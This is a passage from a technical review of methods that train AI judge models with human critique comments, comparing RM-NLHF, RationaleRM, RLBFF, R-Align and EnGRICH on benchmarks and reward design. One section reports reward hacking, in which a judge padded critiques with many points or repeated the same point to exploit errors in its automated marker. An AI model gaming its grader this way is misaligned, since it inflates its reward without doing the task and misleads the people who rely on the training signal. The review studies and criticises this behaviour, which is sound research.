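The annotation guidelines that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA publish with the dataset contain a case that shows the problem. The user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. Response 2 names England, with the right date and city. Under the guidelines, Response 1 is better because the user asked about the winner.

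An annotator might write only that Response 2 names the wrong winner. Suppose a judge picks Response 1 and makes three correct points: Response 2 names the wrong winner, and Response 1 gives the wrong date and the wrong city. If the marker counts all three as decisive, F1 is 0.5 and the critique counts as flawed. If it counts the date and city as minor, F1 is 1. The bonus therefore depends on which points the marker counts as decisive, as well as on what the judge found.

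Short comments make this worse. The older HelpSteer2-Preference dataset did not limit annotators to a sentence or two, and its comments average 483 characters, compared with 215 in HelpSteer3. In the same keyword count, 67.7 percent of the older comments mention correctness and 46.5 percent mention length or detail, compared with 49.4 and 31.2 percent in HelpSteer3. The two datasets have different requests, but the NVIDIA team also attributes the difference to the longer comments, which give annotators room to name more of their reasons. So an annotator who doesn't mention a fault in a HelpSteer3 comment may still have noticed it and thought it important.

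### Checking the marker on 49 critiques

Before training, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba hand-labelled 49 machine-written critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs as correct or incorrect, based on whether each critique accurately identified the problems in the answers. They then tried three automatic ways of reproducing those labels. In the first, they asked a language model whether the critique was accurate, without showing it the human comment. The other two methods compared the critique with the human comment, using either every point or only the decisive ones.

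They adopted the comparison on decisive points, which agreed with the hand labels on 42 of the 49 critiques (85.71 percent). That is decent, but with so few critiques the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 93 percent. Each critique moves the rate by about two percentage points, so a lead of two or three critiques over asking a model directly would not mean much. Asking directly also avoids penalising a judge for noticing something the annotators left out, an advantage that could grow as models improve.

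A marker that is wrong on one critique in seven also distorts the measured shares of flawed critiques. If it is wrong equally often on sound and flawed critiques, the 26 percent measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro corresponds to a true share of about 17 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34 percent to about 27 percent. The small judge's share would barely change, from a true 42 percent to a measured 44 percent. The three judges would stay in the same order, but the two strong ones would look worse than they are.

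### How the bonus changes the update

The four rollouts on the Python item, where the annotators preferred Response 1 for its complete code, show what the bonus does in GRPO. With a bonus of 0.5, the rewards become:

| Rollout | Choice | Reason the judge gives | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response 1 | The user gets complete code with the change in place | 1.5 | +1.35 | +1 |
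| 2 | Response 1 | It thanks the user politely | 1 | +0.58 | +1 |
| 3 | Response 2 | It is shorter | 0 | −0.96 | −1 |
| 4 | Response 2 | It explains the effect of the change | 0 | −0.96 | −1 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.65. Rollout 1 now gets more than twice the credit of rollout 2, whereas outcome reward gave them equal credit. This assumes the marker counts rollout 1 as a match. One annotator criticised Response 2 for leaving out the rest of the program, while the judge praised Response 1 for including it. Under a strict reading of the matching rule, those are different points because they concern different answers.

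The rollout that cites politeness still gets a positive advantage, because its reward is higher than those of the two rollouts that chose the wrong response. The bonus would have more effect if all four rollouts chose Response 1, two because its code is complete and two because it is polite. With outcome reward alone, all four would get the same reward, and the judge would learn nothing from them. With the bonus, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update makes the judge less likely to cite politeness.

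The size of the bonus makes no difference in such a group, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same four advantages. The drawback is that a marking mistake in such a group carries as much weight as a wrong choice does in an evenly split group.

Wang and colleagues give the bonus only when the judge's choice is right, a rule they call outcome regularization. Without it, a judge could write that Response 1 has the complete code, pick Response 2 anyway, and still be rewarded for its critique. When they removed the rule, training looked the same at first, but later the judge stopped improving or got worse. A drawback of the rule is that when every rollout chooses wrongly on a hard pair, all the rewards are 0, even for a rollout that found the real fault.

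### MetaRM and the pairs without human comments

Of the 164,062 training pairs, 36,255 (22 percent) come with human comments, all of them from HelpSteer3. The other 127,807 have only labels and cover general chat, code, mathematics, safety, instruction following and social media writing. For these, Wang and colleagues train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if there had been a human critique to compare it with.

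MetaRM starts as the same model as the judge, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The researchers sample eight outputs from the untrained judge for each HelpSteer3 pair, compute their rewards using the human comments, and train MetaRM to predict those rewards by minimising the squared error. On a label-only pair, a wrong choice still gets a reward of 0. A right choice gets 1 plus a bonus equal to the amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1, up to the maximum bonus. For a right choice, a prediction of 1.3 therefore gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.

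The judge's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM that has seen only the early ones gradually loses its ability to mark them. Wang and colleagues therefore update it at every step:

1. The judge writes critiques for a batch of pairs, some with human comments and some without.
2. GPT-5 mini marks the critiques for which human comments exist.
3. MetaRM trains on those marks.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts rewards for the remaining critiques.
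5. The judge trains on both sets of rewards.

The updated version of MetaRM stayed accurate throughout training when checked against marks based on human comments, while a fixed version started at a similar level and became less accurate.

To find out whether any of this was necessary, they split HelpSteer3 in half and hid the comments of one half. They trained two small reasoning models for 150 steps, one based on Alibaba's Qwen and one on Meta's Llama, and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks:

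| Reward on the half without comments | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 53.47 | 61.68 |
| Outcome reward and fixed MetaRM | 54.93 | 62.73 |
| Outcome reward and updated MetaRM | 55.52 | 63.56 |
| Updated MetaRM only | 55.79 | 61.43 |

The first row shows the obvious approach, which gives the judge the bonus where human comments exist and the plain outcome reward elsewhere. Wang and colleagues report that this did worse than using outcome reward alone on both halves, which they attribute to conflicting signals. On a pair with comments, a right choice with a poor reason can score below the group's average, while the same output on a pair without comments gets the full reward. The judge can't tell from a pair which rule applies, because the two halves are random samples of one dataset.

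That explains why the judge would learn less from the comments. It is less clear why good guidance on half the data should be worse than none, and the researchers do not test their explanation. They call the result catastrophic, which seems too strong, since the Qwen judge still improved on its untrained score of 52.14 and finished about two points behind the version with an updated MetaRM.

Updating MetaRM added only 0.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama over leaving it fixed. More aggressive updating, with a higher learning rate and two passes per round, lowered the Qwen average to 54.07. Removing the outcome reward from the half of the data without comments gave the best result for Qwen and the worst for Llama, whose accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 51.96 to 35.62 percent. Relying on a MetaRM without human labels can evidently reduce accuracy sharply.

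With updates, the judge did about as well as one trained with human comments on both halves. This is a favourable test, though, because MetaRM only had to predict marks for more pairs of the kind it had trained on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for other kinds of data, which make up 78 percent of the pairs in their main experiment.

### Benchmark accuracy

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 164,062 pairs. They started from two reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and tested only on benchmarks published no more than a month before those models, or later. This ruled out RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which the models might have encountered in training. For the 7B judge they also ran a version with the same data and settings but no critique reward, which gives the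 fairest comparison:

| Benchmark | Outcome reward only | With critique reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.25 | 73.81 | +2.56 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.40 | 57.57 | +3.17 |
| SCAN-HPD | 67.09 | 68.22 | +1.13 |
| HREF | 66.50 | 69.26 | +2.76 |
| LitBench | 65.40 | 65.83 | +0.43 |
| WQ-Arena | 53.14 | 54.16 | +1.02 |
| WPB | 53.25 | 55.21 | +1.96 |
| Average of the seven | 61.58 | 63.44 | +1.86 |

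The paper reports an average of 64.81 for the judge with the critique reward, which would make the gain over the outcome-only judge 3.23 points. But the seven results in its table average 63.44. The outcome-only judge's average is correct, so the error overstates the gain by over 70 percent. A revised version, which cites papers from February 2026, still gives 64.81.

The corrected gain is smaller, but all seven benchmarks still improve. The gain does not depend on the repeated pairs in HelpSteer3, since the other six benchmarks improve by 1.7 points on average. The paper gives one result per setting, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would differ.

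The correction also weakens two smaller findings, including the benefit of giving the bonus only for right choices. Without that rule the average is 62.82, so the rule adds 0.6 points rather than the 2.0 implied by the printed average. The judge did better without the rule on two of the benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also trained MetaRM on the label-only pairs, using the correctness of the choice as a stand-in for the missing marks. This gave 63.33, against 63.44 when MetaRM trained on HelpSteer3 alone. They take the difference as a sign that HelpSteer3's comments are broad enough to train MetaRM by themselves, but after the correction the two results are practically tied.

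The comparison with other research groups' judges overstates the benefit of the critique reward. RM-R1, a judge trained with outcome reward from the same 7B model, averages 57.59, almost six points below RM-NLHF. But Wang and colleagues' own outcome-only version already scores four points higher than RM-R1, so about two thirds of the lead must come from the training data or other settings, and only the rest from the critique reward.

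Conventional reward models with about 8 billion parameters also beat the 7B judge, with averages from 65.71 to 68.67. The 32B judge averages 72.96, ahead of a conventional model with 70 billion parameters (71.82) and behind OpenAI's GPT-5 (74.56). The published comparison of rewards covers only the 7B judge, so the critique reward's contribution at 32B is unknown.

Evidence from outside the group is less favourable. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RM-NLHF with outcome reward on two other models. RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points higher on one and 0.2 points lower on the other.

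### Using the judge to train, select and revise answers

Wang and colleagues also tested how well their judge works for training other models. They trained two copies of the 7B DeepSeek model on HelpSteer3 requests, one with rewards from the RM-NLHF judge and the other with rewards from the outcome-only judge. These judges choose between two answers, but GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so the researchers ran a double-elimination tournament among the sampled answers and turned the results into scores.

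After 100 training steps, four language models compared the two copies' answers to Arena-Hard 2.0, a set of difficult chatbot requests. On average, they preferred the copy trained with the RM-NLHF judge 52.3 percent of the time and the other copy 39.4 percent. The margin was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator, but between 5 and 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. Longer answers can't explain the preference, because the copy trained with the RM-NLHF judge wrote shorter ones. No people took part in the evaluation.

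A judge can also improve answers without further training, by picking the best of several samples or by writing a critique for an editor to act on. Each cell in the next table shows the result with the outcome-only judge first and the RM-NLHF judge second. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and HumanEval+ contains programming problems. Without a judge, the DeepSeek model scores 62.92, 77.13 and 3.39.

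| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 answers | 63.65 / 64.90 | 76.30 / 76.95 | 3.69 / 3.56 |
| Best of 4 answers | 65.45 / 66.80 | 75.77 / 81.04 | 3.93 / 3.85 |
| Best of 8 answers | 65.99 / 67.60 | 75.00 / 85.98 | 4.30 / 4.64 |
| Revision using the critique | 67.01 / 68.40 | 82.32 / 87.20 | 6.55 / 7.03 |

In programming, the outcome-only judge's picks were slightly worse than the model's average answer even with two programs to choose from, and they got worse as the number of programs grew. The RM-NLHF judge's picks improved with more programs, and it led by 11 points with the most programs to choose from. On MATH500 its lead was less than two points. On Arena-Hard the outcome-only judge was slightly ahead with two and four answers, but all the scores are so low that these differences mean little.

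Revision is the better test of the critiques because a critique has to help the editor, not just resemble a human comment. The researchers used the RM-NLHF judge to select two answers in every case, then had each judge write a critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro used each critique to combine the answers into a new one. Because it is much stronger than the model that wrote the answers and could have solved many of the problems itself, the researchers told it to change only what the critique called for. With the RM-NLHF critiques, it scored 4.9 points higher on HumanEval+ and 1.4 points higher on MATH500.

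The experiment didn't include a run in which the editor worked without a critique, so it can't show how much the critiques contributed in total, or how well Gemini obeyed the instruction. But both judges' critiques went to the same editor under the same rules, so the difference between the two judges is good evidence that the critique reward improved the content of the critiques.

On the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, the RM-NLHF judge also used more varied wording, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. Words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" became rarer. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from superficial praise to real diagnosis. That may be partly right, but the marking rules also give fatal errors a special status, so a judge could do well by describing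 ordinary faults as fatal, and word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

The paper also reports that when the trained judge chose correctly, its critiques were flawed less often than those of other judges of similar size. The judge was trained on nearly the same measure, so the revision results are stronger evidence.

### The cost of marking critiques

A training step for the 7B judge takes 156 seconds with outcome reward and 289 seconds with the critique reward, because marking the critiques with GPT-5 mini takes nearly two minutes, while checking a choice against a label is almost instant. The researchers cut this to 196 seconds, 26 percent more than with outcome reward, by marking finished critiques while the judge was still writing others. For the 32B judge, the increase was 17 percent, from 655 to 766 seconds.

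These figures leave out the fees for GPT-5 mini. With 256 pairs per step and eight rollouts for each, a typical step has about 450 critiques to mark, and 1,200 steps have more than half a million. MetaRM also adds a second model about the same size as the judge, which GRPO was designed to avoid. The finished judge needs neither GPT-5 mini nor the second model.

### How the judge gamed the marking

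An early version of the reward used recall instead of F1, so it measured only how many of the human's points the judge made. The judge learned to hack this reward by writing huge numbers of points, and its benchmark accuracy fell as its reward rose. For example, a critique with twenty points that include all three of the human's has perfect recall, but its F1 is only 6/23, or 0.26, which is too low to get the bonus under the final rule.

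The problem continued with F1. When Wang and colleagues trained for longer with F1 and MetaRM, the critiques became extremely long, the critique reward rose implausibly, and the reward for correct choices fell. The judge had learned to repeat the same point over and over. Repetition should not raise the reward if the marking is accurate, because the marker is supposed to count each distinct point once, so the judge was presumably exploiting mistakes by GPT-5 mini, MetaRM or both.

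The researchers responded by adding a check to the marking instructions. The marker now looks for repetition first and gives an F1 of 0 if it finds any. This check covers the pairs with human comments, but MetaRM does not follow written instructions and can only learn to penalise repetition from GPT-5 mini's marks on HelpSteer3. On most of the training data, the protection therefore depends on how well MetaRM learns the rule. The check also targets only the one trick that the researchers noticed, and a judge trained this way might learn another.

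### Limits acknowledged by the researchers

Wang and colleagues attribute some of the instability in training to the marker's errors, which they say also limit the judge's accuracy. They expect that larger judges could mark their own critiques against the human ones, which would remove the need to pay for an outside model. However, the judge's blind spots would then affect its marks.

They also acknowledge that the method depends on good human critiques, which are expensive to collect. What HelpSteer3's annotators considered decisive may not be decisive for people in other regions or cultures, and MetaRM would apply those annotators' priorities to every label-only pair in the training data.

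The method also needs something to compare a critique with. Wang and colleagues think it could work for true-or-false questions or for mathematical proofs with a known solution, but not for fully open-ended tasks that have neither human critiques nor another way to check correctness. They add that human critiques may not be necessary for this kind of training, but leave this to further research.

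## Splitting a human comment into reasons that can be checked one by one

RM-NLHF compares a judge's whole critique with a human comment, and the reward can depend on which points the marking model counts as decisive. Three other methods make the human comment more explicit before marking. RationaleRM splits it into a list of separate reasons, and RLBFF turns it into yes-or-no questions about a response. R-Align has a language model write a reference explanation, and the judge's explanation must agree with it.

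In an invented example, a user asks for an account of the first Moon landing in at most 50 words. Response A gives the correct date, 20 July 1969, and is 45 words long. Response B puts the landing in 1968 and is 80 words long. The annotator prefers A and writes, "B gets the date wrong and ignores the word limit."

### Atomic reasons and one-to-one matching

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human comments into atomic reasons, each making a single point. The researchers, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, published their code as RationaleRM. Li and colleagues later retested the method, calling it RC-GRPO.

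OpenAI's GPT-5 does the splitting. It keeps concrete points that rest on evidence, drops generic or purely subjective ones, and removes repeats. The Moon comment becomes a list of two:

1. B gives the wrong date.
2. B exceeds the 50-word limit.

The researchers read 93 such lists and found that they reflected the original comments faithfully.

The judge also writes a list of reasons, with the most important first, and then chooses a response. Another language model compares every human reason with every reason on the judge's list and scores each pair from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same point with the same key evidence. "B ignores the instructions" would get 0 because it doesn't specify which instruction.

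Each reason can be matched only once, so a judge can't get full credit with one broad complaint. The method pairs the two lists in the way that gives the highest total score, S. The item's rationale consistency is S / n, where n is the number of human reasons. If a judge writes "B has the wrong year and is too long" as one entry, that entry can match only one of the two human reasons, so the result is 0.5.

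### Judges with similar accuracy and different reasons

To compare 19 existing models, Wang and colleagues at Qwen sampled 250 items from each of the four parts of HelpSteer3 and kept those with three to seven reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap.

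In one item, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, on the theme of playing in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The human list has four reasons:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags.
- A's advertisements are longer than 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models choose B, as the annotators did. o3 finds three of the four reasons. o3-mini finds none, and instead credits B for its emoji and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", without checking their length. Such a judge would presumably give the same credit to a response whose advertisements had that label but were over 100 characters.

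Even the best models reached only about 0.4. The test lowers this figure somewhat, because each model could list only five reasons. On an item with seven human reasons, a perfect list would score 5/7, or 0.71.

The scores hardly depend on which model does the matching. Qwen3 Plus and the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly identical results (R² = 0.983). The ranking of the judges also stayed similar on 207 creative-writing items with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The team had started with 350 items and removed those on which annotators disagreed. These checks show that the measurement is repeatable, but not whether a reason missing from the human list is wrong.

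The Qwen researchers call a right choice with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide different goals. These tests don't check for that, and a judge that relies on shortcuts would produce the same results.

### Rewarding the reasons and the choice together

The training reward is the outcome reward multiplied by average precision (AP), a measure from search engine research. For each reason on the judge's list that matches a human one, AP takes the share of matches among the entries up to and including it. AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons.

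Suppose the judge lists B's wrong year, then A's pleasant tone, then B's length. The matches are in first and third place, so AP = (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the judge lists the tone first, AP = (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. If it then picks B, the reward is 0 for either order.

RM-NLHF gives a correct choice a reward of at least 1 whatever the reasons, but here a correct choice gets 0 if none of its reasons match a human reason. If only the rollout citing complete code matches a human reason, the four rollouts on the Python item get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The rollout that chose correctly because of a polite thank-you now gets the same negative advantage as the two wrong choices.

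Because the reward is this strict, the judge can learn nothing from some items, not even from their labels. For example, if two rollouts choose correctly and two wrongly, but none lists a human reason, all four rewards are 0. This could happen often when comments are short or vague.

AP reduces the incentive to pad the list that RM-NLHF's early recall reward created, but a small one remains because an extra entry at the end never lowers AP and may match a human reason. If the two human reasons are the wrong year and the word limit, listing only the wrong year scores 0.5, while listing it first and the word limit twentieth scores (1 + 2/20) / 2 = 0.55. The five-reason limit applies only in testing, so it does not prevent this padding during training.

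The trained judge reached 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points above judges trained on outcome reward alone. Models trained with its rewards improved by 7 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2. Its rationale consistency was 37 percent, while outcome-only training had lowered consistency to 25 percent. The consistency result is harder to interpret because the training and test comments both come from HelpSteer3, which contains many duplicates.

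The accuracy gains don't have this problem, but they have not appeared in every test. When Li and colleagues retested the method, it could use only the one-fifth of pairs that had critiques, and it did not beat training with an outcome reward on all the pairs.

### Yes-or-no principles

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback", turns human comments into yes-or-no questions. The paper comes from the NVIDIA group that built HelpSteer3, and it uses the critiques in HelpSteer3-Feedback. Each question is about a principle, which is a quality that a response either has or lacks, such as "accuracy of information". For example, one annotator wrote that some corrected code would be better with a comment on the changed line, and this became "includes inline comments: no".

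The process has four steps:

1. **Extraction.** The language model DeepSeek-V3 reads a critique and lists the principles in it. For each one, it quotes the supporting words and answers yes, no or partially.
2. **Checking the quotation.** Software removes a principle if the quoted words don't resemble anything in the critique. This removed only 2.2 percent, but without the demand for a quotation the model often made principles up.
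3. **Removing unclear cases.** The researchers dropped every "partially" (13.8 percent), as well as the principle "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict.
4. **Agreement.** A principle stays only if every other annotator of the response named a similar one. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that software can compare their meanings, measures the similarity, and the threshold is 0.8.

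The last step cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or roughly 33,000 after counting the three annotators' versions as one.

The Moon comment would give "accuracy of information: no" and "adherence to word limit: no", both for Response B. If the other two annotators noticed the wrong date but only one mentioned the length, the word-limit reason is dropped. That leaves one training item, in which the judge reads the request, Response B and the words "accuracy of information", and should answer No. The item doesn't record that the date was the problem.

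Three volunteers checked 126 extractions against the critiques. A majority agreed with 88.9 percent of the extractions, but the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.447).

The agreement filter, as the researchers describe it, also has a weakness, because it compares the names of principles and not the answers. The three annotators of the JavaScript program all wrote about correctness but disagreed about whether the program was correct, so that principle could pass the filter with contradictory answers.

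### Scalar and generative judges from the same principles

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two kinds of judge on these items. The scalar one, based on Llama 3.3 70B, writes no assessment. It answers Yes or No in a single token, and its score is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

A probability of 0.9 for Yes gives a log-probability difference of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.2 gives about −1.4. The generative judge, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons in writing before it answers. It is trained with GRPO, and its reward is the same log-probability difference. Both judges rate one response at a time, so the order of two responses can't influence them. Order does affect some judges that compare pairs. For example, RewardAnything scored 77.1 percent on JudgeBench when the better answer came first and 65.1 percent when it came second.

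Neither judge gets a reward for naming the right error. A judge that answers No about Response B because of its prose is marked just as correct as one that found the 1968 error. RLBFF therefore still uses a kind of outcome reward, though on narrower questions, and it can still reward a lucky guess.

For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional Bradley–Terry model on preference labels for the same requests and responses:

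| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Scalar, trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Scalar, many principles, one picked for each test category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| The same judge, always asked about "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Generative, one principle picked for each test category | 86.2 | 81.4 |

The scalar judge beats the Bradley–Terry model by 5.1 and 7.4 points, but someone has to choose the principle it applies. The researchers chose one for each category of each benchmark. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the leads shrank to 3.4 and 2.0 points.

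Some of their choices give the judge information that the Bradley–Terry model lacks. RM-Bench has one group of unsafe requests that a model should refuse and another group of requests that it should answer. The researchers asked about "safety compliance" for one group and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the other, which practically reveals whether refusing is right. With these hints, the scalar judge scored 96.9 percent on safety. Without them it scored 92.2, close to the Bradley–Terry model's 91.4. For the reasoning problems in JudgeBench, they used "ethical compliance", which doesn't describe the task and may have been picked because it scored well.

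Small changes in wording also seem to matter. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, asking about "accuracy" gave 74.0 percent, while asking about "accuracy of information" gave 70.1 percent.

The scalar judge's gain over the Bradley–Terry model holds up best on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The judge scores 80.5 percent there, and 79.6 with the fixed principle, compared with 64.2 for the Bradley–Terry model. It does slightly worse than the Bradley–Terry model on the easy part, where style favours the right answer. Training on explicit principles evidently made the judge depend less on style. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, however, the overall lead was only about one point on each benchmark.

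The NVIDIA team also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs that test qualities such as clarity and avoiding repetition. The scalar judge scored 91.6 percent, the Bradley–Terry model 89.5 and the generative judge 83.8. The researchers suspect that reasoning models focus too much on correctness. The small differences are weak evidence because the pairs come from the HelpSteer3 validation set, which shares many items with the training data.

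Finally, they used the generative judge's rewards to train a policy, the model that answers users. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 percent, compared with 47.5 percent when the Bradley–Terry model supplied the reward. This large difference can't be credited to the principles alone, because the two judges have different base models and only one of them reasons before scoring.

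### R-Align and its machine-written references

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the explanation in one piece and checks only whether the judge identifies what really decided the preference. It does this by comparing the judge's explanation with a reference explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the references.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini received up to three human comments per pair and merged them into one explanation. It was instructed to treat the annotators' findings as true and to follow the majority. The other training data, which make up most of the total, had no comments, so Gemini received only the label and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no important difference, it had to justify the label with minor ones.

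Having a model write the explanation for a human label can produce reasons nobody held. On PPE-Preference, a set of human votes the researchers used for testing, Gemini 3 Pro's own judgment agrees with the label on 62.7 percent of pairs. It also wrote reference explanations for the other 37 percent, arguing for the answer it would have rejected.

During training, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracts the decisive factors from the reference and checks whether the judge's explanation includes them. The reward is 1 if the choice is right and the explanation passes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained judges based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B this way, using Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO.

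For the Moon pair, Gemini would merge the comment with those of the other annotators, perhaps concluding that A wins mainly because B's date is wrong. The next table compares the reward with RationaleRM's when the judge correctly picks A:

| Reasons the judge gives | RationaleRM | R-Align |
|---|---|---|
| B has the wrong year; B is too long | 1 | 1 |
| B has the wrong year | 0.5 | 1 if the checker considers the date sufficient, otherwise 0 |
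| B is too long | 0.5 | Probably 0 |
| A is nicer to read | 0 | 0 |

RationaleRM gives partial credit, while R-Align depends on a single verdict from the checker. The checker is reasonably reliable but not excellent. Human annotators repeated the check on 53 explanations, and Gemini matched them with an F1 of 0.90. GPT-OSS-120B, the cheaper model used in training, matched Gemini with an F1 of 0.84 on HelpSteer3.

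### The effect on policies trained with the judge

Lai and colleagues call a right choice with a failed explanation "spurious correctness". On HelpSteer3, 40.0 percent of the untrained 14B judge's right choices were spurious in this sense. Outcome reward improved accuracy but raised the share to 46.9 percent, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2 percent. For the 8B judge, outcome reward barely changed the share (45.8 to 44.6 percent), and R-Align lowered it to 34.6 percent. R-Align also matched or exceeded outcome reward's accuracy in nearly every comparison, though the gain was usually less than a point.

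The researchers then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. For every request, the policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The policy's average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and chat was 53.9 before training. Afterwards it was:

| Training of the judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
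|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

R-Align leads outcome reward by a little over two points with both judges, but the gain is uneven. With the 8B judge, the policy's score rose from 58.3 to 64.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems but fell from 30.3 to 26.9 on instruction following. Still, this directly compares judges that differ only in their reward, and it is better evidence than most of the judge benchmarks provide.

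R-Align's gain is weaker evidence that human comments help. The references gave R-Align's judges access to a much stronger model's reasoning, while the outcome-only judges got labels. Lai and colleagues don't separate the references based on human comments from those that Gemini wrote from a label alone, so the gain could come mostly from Gemini.

They also claim that spurious correctness predicts a policy's quality far better than accuracy does. Across the judges on HelpSteer3, the policies' averages correlated at 0.95 with the share of pairs on which the judge got both the choice and the explanation right, and at only 0.37 with plain accuracy. Much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B, which had normal accuracy but 59 percent spurious correctness, and whose policy got worse during training. Without it, the six judges in the table above give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81,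 so checking explanations still has an advantage, but a much smaller one.

Training the 14B judge with outcome reward made its explanations worse, but the policy trained with that judge still did slightly better than the one trained with the untrained judge.

### Weight, severity and context

A person who writes "B gets the date wrong and ignores the word limit" may consider the wrong date much more serious, but RationaleRM's list gives both faults equal weight. In the Tips item, a judge that mentions the hashtags and the missing theme gets the same rationale consistency, 0.5, as one that mentions the missing product name and the broken limit, although hashtags are a matter of taste and the missing theme is a fault in the response that the annotators preferred.

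AP rewards the judge for listing matching reasons above the others, which only partly supports the Qwen researchers' claim that it encourages the judge to put its core reasons first. Swapping two matching reasons, such as the date and the word limit, doesn't change the score. To reward the right order, the method would also need a ranking of the human reasons.

RLBFF loses severity instead. A date that is wrong by a day and one that is wrong by a century both become "accuracy: no". Likewise, answers of 51 and 500 words get the same "no" for a 50-word limit. The NVIDIA researchers chose this deliberately, arguing that people use words like "slightly" differently and that nobody can tell whether "partially" means 10 percent or 90. That is a fair defence of yes-or-no answers, even though they discard information about degree.

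Their agreement filter may do more harm, because it removes whatever only one person noticed. If one annotator of the medicine leaflet spots the missing "not" in the alcohol warning and two others comment on the style, the filter deletes the most important finding. Translation experts often miss errors on a first pass, so such cases are probably common. The researchers accept that the filter discards correct principles, and they tested looser and stricter thresholds. A threshold of 0.7 kept almost three times as many principles but lowered JudgeBench accuracy from 76.3 to 72.3 percent. That result supports the filter on average but is little evidence of how it handles rare, serious errors.

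The remaining principles also lack context. More than half of the 1,414 distinct principles are a single word, such as "clarity". When RLBFF trains a policy, the judge scores each answer only on the principle attached to that request. If "accuracy" is the only principle kept from the Moon comment, a 500-word answer gets full reward as long as it is accurate.

R-Align deals most directly with how much each reason should count. Gemini's instructions include a "materiality principle", under which objective errors count for more than taste when annotators disagree, and small complaints about wording count for less. A paragraph can also preserve how reasons relate to each other, for instance that B is too long because it includes a necessary warning. The drawback is that Gemini determines what was material, and the annotators never confirm that it interpreted their comments correctly.

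All of these methods except RLBFF, which ignores reasons, can also penalize a valid reason that the human comment or the reference leaves out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it mostly theoretical because strong models rarely fail their check. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with reasoning failed it on 11.7 percent of its correct choices, and Gemini 3 Pro on 5.6 percent. The Gemini 3 Pro figure is weak evidence because that model also wrote the references and did the checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 12.4 percent in this test, but on 26.1 percent when the RM-NLHF researchers compared its critiques with the human comments.

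## Learning to write the checklist from a small set of human critiques

Most preference data has labels but no human comments. RM-NLHF trains a second model to predict the missing marks, and R-Align has a strong model write an explanation for each label. EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, uses a small set of human critiques to teach a model to write a checklist of the points a good critique should make. The model then writes a checklist for every training pair, including those without human comments.

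The training set has 60,000 pairs. Only 12,000 of them, all from HelpSteer3, come with human comments. The other 48,000 have only labels. They consist of 16,000 general requests, 8,000 mathematics problems, and 6,000 pairs each for code, safety, instruction following and writing.

The researchers also retrained two earlier critique rewards on the same base models, so their paper provides the best like-for-like comparison so far. The earlier rewards gained little or nothing over outcome reward, while EnGRICH gained about three points. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the human critiques.

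### Writing and marking a checklist

EnGRICH trains the judge using two other components, together called MetaCritic. One of them, the checklist writer, reads the request and the two responses and lists one to five concrete claims, each about one response. It is not given the human comment or the preference label, and its instructions forbid naming an overall winner.

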